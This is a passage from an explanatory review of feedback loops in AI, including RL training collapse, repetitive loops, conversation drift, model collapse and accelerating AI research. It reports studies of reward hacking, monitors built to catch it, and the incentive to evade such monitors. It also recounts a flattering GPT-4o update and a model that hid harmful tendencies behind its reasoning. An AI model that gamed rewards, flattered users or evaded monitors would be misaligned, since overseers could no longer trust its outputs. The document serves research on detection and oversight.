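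Wang also built a warning rule from this mechanism. It flags a bonus as dangerous if the bonus still varies between attempts and that variation dominates the adjusted scores. The rule warned of three collapses that Wang had not used to develop it, 13 to 73 steps in advance, and raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. The flagged run later turned out to perform below the baseline, so that alarm may have been partly right.

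This is some of the best evidence for advance warning in reinforcement learning, but the sample is small, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 30% and the false-alarm rate as high as about 40%. The rule also depends on knowing how this particular bonus causes collapse.

### Telling stability from delay

Large training systems often generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, because waiting for the slowest attempt would leave computers idle. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this delay leads to collapse, an abrupt and severe drop in reward. In models with 1 and 3 billion weights, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the outdated copy, so refreshing half as often requires about half the learning rate.

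They explain this with a feedback loop in which outdated attempts push the model further in the direction it has recently moved. Let s be the strength of this drift, between 0 and 1, and γ the gain, which grows with the delay and the learning rate. In one version of their model, each refresh changes s to

γs/√(1 + γ²s²).

The threshold is a gain of γ = 1. At a gain of 0.9, any drift dies out. At 1.1, it settles at 42% of its maximum strength, and at 2, it settles at 87%. Even after the drift levels off, the model keeps moving until it leaves the region where the outdated attempts are a reliable guide, and then the reward collapses.

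Lowering the learning rate can bring the gain below one, but it may only postpone the collapse. Among runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a run collapses at step 1,000, halving the learning rate may stabilize it or may delay the collapse until around step 2,000, and a test that stops at step 1,500 would not show which. Song, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a recipe for as long as the developers intend to train.

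The cosine between successive gradients is a possible warning signal. It is near 0 when the gradients point in unrelated directions and 1 when they point the same way, so persistent drift should raise it. But the noisiest weights dominate the cosine, so it can miss drift in quieter ones. Suppose a group of weights accounts for 1% of the gradient noise and its signal is as strong as its noise. By Song, Xu and colleagues' formulas, those weights would drift at about 71% of full speed while the cosine was only about 0.01. The cosine may rise only shortly before failure, so a low value does not show that a run is stable.

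### Recognising hacks inside the model

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor for reward hacking before a model had begun to hack. They had another language model write examples of hacking, of considering a hack and rejecting it, and of honest work. They ran these texts through a 20-billion-parameter coding model that almost never hacked, and trained the monitor on that model's internal states. They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

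The monitor distinguished hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUC of 0.995. It flagged every response labelled as a hack and wrongly flagged 14 of the 553 responses tested. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to hacking. In one, the model committed to an exploit but reached its length limit before giving its final answer.

The examples depicted weaknesses that the researchers already knew about, so these results show that the monitor can detect anticipated hacks, but not that it would detect a new kind. The monitor also cannot forecast when hacking will become common, because it only measures whether a response contains hacking. If it flags 1% of responses now, that share could grow or disappear over the next 100 steps.

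Within a single response, the model's internal states began to shift towards hacking before the first token labelled as a hack, which leaves time to intervene in that response. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered those states away from hacking, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to 0%, although more responses ended without an answer. Using the monitor to guide training kept hacking near zero for twice the original training time. Such training creates the same incentive to evade detection that Deng and colleagues warn about, so a separate check on the outputs remains important.

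### Do dashboards give 30 to 100 steps of notice?

Developers usually watch simpler signals. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The book is based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors. Verma recommends watching five quantities and setting the warning levels in advance.

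| Quantity | Suggested warning sign | Harmless change that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens | Below 0.10 for about ten steps | Growing confidence in correct answers |
| Spread of rewards within a group | Falls towards zero | Solving nearly every task |
| Drift from the starting model | KL divergence above about 0.5 | Learning a new skill |
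| Gradient size | Sudden spikes | A brief disturbance that passes |
| Format errors | A rising share of unreadable outputs | A switch to harder tasks |

Verma presents these levels as starting points and advises developers to measure their own. The chapter does not say how many failed runs the estimate of 30 to 100 steps is based on, or how many healthy runs crossed the same levels. The estimate therefore reflects a practitioner's experience and has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. In the 375-billion-weight model, unusually large gradients appeared only about ten steps before loss spikes.

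The spread of rewards is especially hard to interpret. When attempts score either 0 or 1, the spread is largest at a success rate of 50%, so it also shrinks as a healthy run approaches 100%. If only hacks score 1, the spread rises as hacking grows from 1% to 50% of attempts and falls beyond that, so an alarm for low spread would go off after the onset of hacking.

Verma's explanation of this alarm also conflicts with the Dark Room result. According to Verma, a spread near zero means training no longer receives a useful signal. But Wang found that a tiny spread can have as much influence as a large one, because GRPO divides by it. A developer who logs only the total spread could mistake a dangerous bonus for a harmless lack of feedback.

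Drift can fail in the opposite way, by barely rising while hacking spreads. If hacking grows from 1% to 50% of responses, the KL divergence between the old and new models must be at least 1.6 per response. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that minimum is 0.0016 per token, far below a limit of 0.5. The real drift may be larger, but it won't necessarily reach the limit.

A warning that the reward is about to collapse is also of little use against hacking, because hacking raises the reward. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy for such cases is a separate test that does not feed into the reward. It detects the divergence between reward and accuracy only after it has begun, but that is better than trusting the reward curve.

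### Has hacking ever faded by itself?

The experiments described here include no reported run in which hacking became common and then faded without intervention. Two of the eight settings studied by Wang, Hao and colleagues showed no hacking, so they provide no evidence about whether a rise in hacking will stop once it has begun.

The studies report no runs in which hacking spiked and then subsided, but this is weak evidence that such runs don't exist, because the studies weren't designed to count them. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first time hacking reaches 50%, which doesn't distinguish a run that later falls back to 5% from one that rises to 100% and stays there. Developers who stop a run when they notice hacking also don't learn whether it would have subsided.

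Hacking could fade if honest attempts came to earn more than the hack. Suppose the hack earns 0.8 on average, while honest attempts earn 0.2 at first and 0.95 once the model has learned the task. The hack spreads until honest attempts earn 0.8, and after that training makes it less common. This reversal depends on the model continuing to make honest attempts. Once hacking makes up 99% of attempts, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no honest attempt, so the model may never learn enough for the reversal to begin.

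In the experiments with planted flaws, giving better answers would not have removed a model's incentive to use the shortcut. The shortcut added 0.5 to the reward for any answer, good or bad, so a model gained by using it unless doing so lowered the clean reward by at least that much.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs that record hacking at every step. Researchers could use them for a first count of runs in which hacking passed 50% and later fell below, say, 10% under an unchanged training recipe. They would also need to read a sample of the later outputs to check that the model had stopped hacking rather than become better at hiding it.

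## Conversations and models trained on their own output

Some feedback loops need no reward. A chatbot reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Each round of the loop takes seconds or minutes in a conversation and one model generation in retraining.

### Alarms for repetitive loops

Language models sometimes get stuck in loops, repeating themselves without stopping. Of the alarms tested in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, probes gave the earliest warnings of these loops, but how early depended on the model. The researchers used three models and sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. An answer failed if it fell into a loop that lasted until the limit, and the onset was the first token of the first loop. They set each alarm's threshold on separate data so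 that at most 5% of healthy answers would trigger it, then recorded when it first went off.

The table shows the results for probes that read one layer of the unmodified model.

| Model | Failures detected | First alarm before onset | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
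| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUC for separating failed answers from healthy ones does not show this difference. It exceeds 0.99 for all three probes, and also for a rule that triggers only at the last permitted token, after the loop has filled the answer.

On Apertus and Llama, the probes flagged more tokens as the loop approached. On Mistral, they flagged about as many tokens just before the loop began as they did much earlier, so the model's internal states may contain little sign of a loop until it begins. Training extra weights in the layers below the probe raised Mistral's share of early alarms to 39% at best. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the simpler probes' share of early alarms fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

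Even the good results include many false alarms. On Apertus, 116 test answers failed, about 3% of the total, and the alarm went off before about 76 of these failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, there were also roughly 200 false alarms, so about 28% of the alarms raised before any failure were correct.

Some answers loop for a while and then finish normally, which makes them self-limiting spikes. The researchers count them as healthy, along with answers that never loop. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show whether the probes can distinguish a loop that will stop from one that won't.

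### Conversations that fail quietly

A conversation can also go wrong while every reply looks sensible. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built 100-turn conversations in which a user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and at every turn asks about the current state. A program calculates the right answers and controls how hard the questions are. The model sees either the whole conversation, including its own replies, or only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state.

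| Model | Accuracy, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The collapse also happened in conversations where the questions stayed easy. In the full conversations, the error rate rose from about 40% and levelled off on its own only after reaching about 90%.

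The summary shortens the text, removes old replies and corrects mistakes at once, so this comparison cannot show how much damage the model's own replies did. Şenol isolated their effect better with 48 short maths problems. Keeping the model's replies in its context lowered the success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B.

Şenol then looked for warning signs that can be measured without knowing the right answers. Stability measures how similar several replies to the same message are, and coherence measures whether the steps of an argument avoid contradicting each other. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. When Şenol replayed the maths problems as a sequence, the model's coherence rose as its accuracy fell. A model that has the wrong stock count can reason from it without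 contradiction and give the same wrong answer every time.

No detector passed any of Şenol's three tests. The first was to detect the initial collapse, but this began at turn 1, so there was no healthy period for comparison. The second was to detect planned increases in difficulty in the conversations with summaries. A rule based on coherence detected 11 of 18 increases for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in conversations without an increase, in 6 of 12 for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. The third was to give an alarm before accuracy itself did, and no signal did so consistently across models.

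Short records explain part of the failure. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy over 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A single check with a 5% false-alarm rate then has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 points. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and keeps the same overall false-alarm rate, the drop has to be about 38 points. Pooling six conversations reduces these figures to 10 and 15 points. A company with many similar conversations could therefore detect a problem that no single conversation would reveal, provided it can check the answers.

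### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models usually drift to a stable distance from their instructions. They asked models to rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns, while new requests pushed against those rules. They measured drift, D, as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, and fitted the equation

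D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t.

If b is between −2 and 0, drift settles around −a/b. This level was estimated at 14.8 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 20.4 for one with 8 billion. In simulated customer-service conversations, drift also stayed within a narrow range, and reminders of the goal lowered average drift by 6% to 12%.

The fitted slopes are weaker evidence of a stabilising force than they seem. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, independently from turn to turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be near −1. The estimate for the larger Llama model was −1.05. The gain from one turn to the next is 1 + b, so almost none of a deviation in D carried over to the next turn. This is evidence against growing drift, but only over eight turns, and Şenol's models were still losing accuracy after that.

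Eight turns also give only seven turn-to-turn changes to fit. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, b was −2.44, which implies a gain of −1.44 and swings that grow every turn. For the larger model, reminders raised the estimated resting level from 14.8 to 15.7, although they were meant to lower it.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied longer exchanges, in which two models debated each of 20 topics for 20 turns. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies ended up in a region typical of that model. Separation scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, where a score above 1 means that the distance to the nearest other model was greater than the model's own spread. Repeated debates led back to similar regions, but a different partner could move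 a model's replies to another region. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. The conversation would then have a gain above one until the replies could hardly become more extreme.

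Some drift reverses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal states move from its usual assistant character. The models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy and generally stayed stable when coding. Some writing conversations began further from the assistant character and moved back towards it.

### How retraining loses rare cases

Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality in models trained repeatedly on model-written data. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) describes how rare patterns fade first, while average performance still looks stable, and then the range of outputs narrows.

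Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a developer trains a model on 128 texts, 5% of them of a rare kind, then trains the next model on 128 texts written by the first, and so on. Suppose each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly.

1. The first model writes 128 texts. The chance that none is of the rare kind is 0.95^128, or about 0.14%.
2. By bad luck, the sample may contain only three rare texts. The next model then writes that kind 2.3% of the time, and the chance of losing it in the following round is about 5%.
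3. Once a sample contains no rare texts, the next model never learns to write them, so the loss is permanent.

By the sixth generation, the rare kind has disappeared in about one case in six. Overall variety shrinks too. With n texts per generation, the chance that two random texts are of different kinds is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 128 texts, it drops to an average of 46% of its original value after 100 generations.

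Model collapse reduces the variance of the outputs within each generation. The standard warning sign is a rise in a different kind of variance, how much a quantity fluctuates over time, and the two can move in opposite directions.

If a share β of every training set is real data, any departure from the real frequencies is multiplied by 1 − β, the loop gain, in each generation. A departure halves in about 7 generations with 10% real data and in about 69 with 1%. If someone slowly reduced the share of real data, the frequencies would fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. But measuring this would take hundreds of generations, and most experiments run for about ten.

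*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves a similar result for models that repeatedly fit a bell curve. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, but the estimate of the average converges more slowly as the share approaches zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work in which stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of training data changes. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes loops that restart from the same base model each time from loops that keep training the same weights. In the second kind, errors can also build up in the weights.

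*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) predicts collapse directly rather than looking for warning signs. The researchers retrain a model for one generation on different mixtures of data and measure how its outputs respond. They combine these measurements with the exact sampling probabilities to forecast six generations. The method doesn't need a long record, but it requires access to the training process.

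### Falling diversity as a warning

Variety shrinks during model collapse, so a fall in variety might serve as a warning. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Silent Collapse* with small language models trained repeatedly on their own stories. The alarm went off when entropy, a measure of variety, fell below half its starting value. A model counted as collapsed when its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there. The alarm came before collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

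All five of these runs collapsed, so they cannot reveal false alarms. Zhang's experiment with GPT-2, an older language model, is more informative because it includes a run with 10% real data.

| Generation | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
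| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The alarm threshold is 1.74, half the starting entropy. The run with real data fell below it at generation 2 and then recovered without any change to the recipe, so this was a false alarm set off by a self-limiting fall. The run that collapsed did not set off the alarm until generation 4, when its perplexity had already more than doubled. For the first three generations, the run that later recovered looked worse on both measures.

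Zhang also tested recovery. Copies from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a collapsing run received the same brief training with 0.5% real data. Their perplexity afterwards was 64, 57, 92 and 124, so the two later copies recovered less well. Longer training with 10% real data brought all four to between 37 and 41. The test covers one run, but it measures resilience more directly than entropy does.

Mullett also proposes using falling diversity, together with rising gain and persistence, as a warning sign. Published curves from a model-collapse experiment moved in the expected directions, but he did not measure false alarms on them.

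### Does an abrupt collapse rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that standard indicators cannot work here because the collapse is abrupt. In their model, the probability P(s) of output s changes in each generation according to

P_{t+1}(s) = (1 − β) P_t(s)^{1/T} / Σ P_t^{1/T} + β/N.

N is the number of possible outputs, and β is again the share of outside data. Here, the outside data contains every output equally often. T is the sampling temperature, and a value below 1 makes common outputs even more common.

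When all outputs are about equally likely, each generation multiplies a small departure from equality by the loop gain, (1 − β)/T, where β is the share of outside data and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, any outside data keeps the gain below one, which fits the result for bell curves. At 0.8, more than 20% of the data must come from outside to keep the departure from growing. This is one way to get a threshold like the one in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which finds that training stays within a stable range only if the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough.

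Once the gain passes one, the model can jump to a state dominated by a single output. With 50 possible outputs and 0.3% outside data, that output makes up about 82% of the total. Slightly raising the temperature afterwards doesn't undo the change. Truong and Truong found a similar jump in a small neural network, and it was also hard to reverse.

Truong and Truong conclude that autocorrelation and variance give no warning, but this does not follow from the abruptness of the transition. A fold is also abrupt and hard to reverse, and they accept that the indicators work there. In their equation, the gain rises to one at the threshold, so recovery must slow. With 0.3% outside data, a small departure takes about 6 generations to halve when 1/T is 0.9, and about 230 when 1/T is 1. With constant sampling noise, the variance of these departures over time would grow more than thirtyfold between those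 two values.

Two points count in their favour. Entropy is a poor measure for detecting the slowing, because near equality it changes only with the square of a departure, so small fluctuations barely affect it. Many real loops also never approach the threshold slowly. Truong and Truong estimate that a well-known model-collapse experiment by Shumailov and colleagues had a gain of 1.06 to 1.36 from the start. At those gains, a small departure doubles every 2 to 12 generations. Measuring that growth from one generation to the next would be more useful than waiting for recovery to slow.

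### Outcomes hidden by intervention

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can create a feedback loop if people rate flattery highly. Users might have tired of the flattery and rated it down, or later updates might have flattered them more. Withdrawing the update was sensible, but it meant nobody found out which would have happened, as with training runs that developers roll back.

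Spikes that end because someone intervenes should count as unknown outcomes. Suppose a company records 100 spikes, of which 60 end by themselves, 10 become runaways, and 30 end because someone intervenes. Without intervention, the share of runaways could have been anywhere from 10% to 40%. Leaving out the 30 stopped cases gives 14%, which is too low if staff tend to intervene in the most dangerous spikes.

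Companies can update a model without changing its name, so a behaviour that seems to outsiders to fade by itself may have faded because of an update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites tests of ChatGPT-5 done two months apart under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the later tests. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

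Changing a setting can also hide a problem without removing it. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as after training on only correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased.

Intervening after an alarm can prevent collapse even if the alarm's timing doesn't matter. Zhang built a system that reduced the share of model-written training data when entropy and other internal measures looked bad. It prevented collapse in every run, while all the runs without it collapsed. But applying the same adjustments in random order also prevented every collapse. So did holding the share of model-written data at 27%, the system's average, and the final models trained this way predicted real text slightly better.

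## Whether AI-assisted AI research is speeding itself up

AI systems now write code, run experiments and search for better algorithms at the companies that build them. If each generation speeds up AI research, the next one arrives sooner. One round of this loop can take months, so any record of it contains few rounds, and nobody can rerun the history of AI research to see how else it might have gone.

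The indicators of critical slowing down do not apply directly here, because AI capability has been rising for years and has no stable state to return to. Subtracting the trend does not help, as Jäger and Füllsack showed with growth curves. Researchers instead estimate the loop gain from data on research inputs and results, and test whether the trend in capability has become steeper.

### The growth equation

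A common model of the research loop is

A' = kA^r,

where A is a measure of AI capability, A' is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r measures the returns to capability. When A rises by 1%, the speed of progress rises by about r%.

If r equals one, A grows exponentially. If r is below one, growth is slower than exponential, though it can still speed up (when r = 0.5, A grows with the square of time). If r is above one, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. The table starts all three cases at A = 1, with k = 1.

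| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |

At time 0.25, the highest value is only 3% above the lowest. At time 2, the curve for r = 1.5 becomes infinite.

The philosopher Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how economists arrive at such an equation. In a standard model of innovation,

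A' = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power, then L is the computing power multiplied by A. Substituting this into the equation gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes if λ is larger than β. For example, with λ = 0.7, r is 1.2 if β is 0.5, but only 0.8 if β is 0.9.

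The equation does contain a kind of recovery, but it is too slow to be useful to an observer. Suppose a lucky discovery puts A 10% above its usual path. This percentage lead changes in proportion to A^(r−1), so it shrinks when r is below one and grows when r is above one. At r = 0.9, A has to double ten times before the lead falls to about 5%. By then, many other discoveries will have hidden the effect of the first.

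### Explosive growth without a vertical limit

In the equation A' = kA^r, growth is faster than exponential when r > 1, and A then becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation. If A' = A log A instead, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one time unit, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other.

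One can test whether an equation has a vertical limit by adding up the time each small increase in A takes, from the starting value to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a limit.

Ord's more important correction concerns the generation time, which is how long each round of the loop takes. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but a company has to train a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite, however strong the feedback.

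A vertical limit requires rounds to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds took 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, continuing in the same pattern, their total would grow without end, so there would be no vertical limit.

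Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and improving a model's basic training takes months. Redesigning the software around a model may take only seconds, but this leaves the model itself unchanged, so the gains would probably run out soon.

He finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. The growth rate would climb as AI took over more of the research, then level off at a fast exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter. Growth would then slow as A approached some ceiling. Such a process would be a runaway in its middle range but self-limiting overall.

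Suppose that a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A is about 310 times its starting size after a year and remains finite at every later date. Under the power-law equation, however, a quantity with rising growth rates would have to become infinite at a finite time. The continuous version of this curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Estimates of r along it are always above one, such as 1.22 when A has grown tenfold and 1.07 when it has grown a thousandfold.

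For this reason, returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will explode. That depends on the returns at every level A has yet to reach, and strong returns later can make up for weak ones now. Ord still counts an r above one as some evidence for an explosion, but he would combine it with evidence on how r is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

### Choosing a scale

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, at a roughly steady pace. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of change.

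Steady growth in one common measure of AI progress corresponds to exponential growth in another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, and the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The two measures are closely related. By the paper's formula, a rise of 0.55 points a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, and doubling the pace to 1.1 points multiplies it by 58.

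Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system makes one mistake in 10 tasks, then one in 100, then none, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite while its accuracy only rises from 90% to 100%. Ord compares METR's time horizon to this measure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

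A vertical asymptote depends less on the choice of scale than the rate of growth does. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, but growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be a straight line on another.

### Estimating the returns to AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether the research loop is strong enough for a software intelligence explosion. Its model has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The model holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed.

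His definition excludes temporary accelerations. If g is the growth rate of AI technology and A its level, an explosion requires the ratio

d ln g / d ln A

to stay above zero as A increases without limit. In other words, each further percentage increase in A must keep raising the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. In the model, this happens only if two returns both exceed one. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the same for the most research that could be done if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back.

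Progress in capability and progress in efficiency can't replace each other. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, the human half becomes a bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output only about sixfold over what humans could do alone. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and total research soon stops growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

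Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, so the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

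He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Returns | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that such noisy data cannot support a precise probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

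An estimate so close to one is also hard to check by waiting. In the model's long run, the growth rate rises by about 5% with each doubling of cumulative research if returns are 1.07, and falls by about 5% if they are 0.93. The first case leads to an explosion and the second to a slowdown, but they would be hard to tell apart using a noisy measure of progress over a few doublings.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer.

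- It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power that their experiments need. Tadepalli calls this one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.
- AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as more efficient, so the model cannot describe an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.
- Some tasks always remain for humans, which makes the model unsuitable for fully automated research.
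- Feedback is continuous, with no minimum generation time. Every lasting acceleration therefore ends in a vertical limit, which is the result that Ord attributes to the choice of equation.

The data have gaps too. The staff growth figures mostly start in late 2022, while the efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. Computing power also grew throughout, although the model is meant to describe a world where computing power doesn't grow.

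### Detecting a doubled pace

A simpler approach is to look for a bend in the capability trend. Ho and colleagues tested how well this works on artificial data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. They simulated models that improved steadily until a certain date and then twice as fast, and gave each model scores on a random selection of benchmarks. They estimated capability from these scores, fitted two straight lines joined at whatever date fitted best, and counted an acceleration if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

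With a realistic amount of noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the realistic level made detection take about four times as long on average, whereas the method detected a fourfold or eightfold acceleration only slightly faster than a doubling. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

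The method was fast, but it often raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one record in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be right. One likely cause is that it searches for the best-fitting date and then compares the slopes against a fixed ratio. The tests for explosive growth in asset prices also search, but they require stronger evidence to compensate for the searching.

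On real data, the method identified a change in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. This 1.95-fold rise was just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used, so the largest acceleration in their record would not have triggered a warning.

Later work strengthens the case that the acceleration is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This penalises curves that fit the past well but predict badly. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale.

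Two straight lines best described those three measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data did not determine the form of growth. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

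An acceleration in the trend therefore does not show that AI is speeding up its own development. The switch to reasoning models could have caused a one-time increase in the pace of progress, without AI doing any of the research. All three accelerating measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning.

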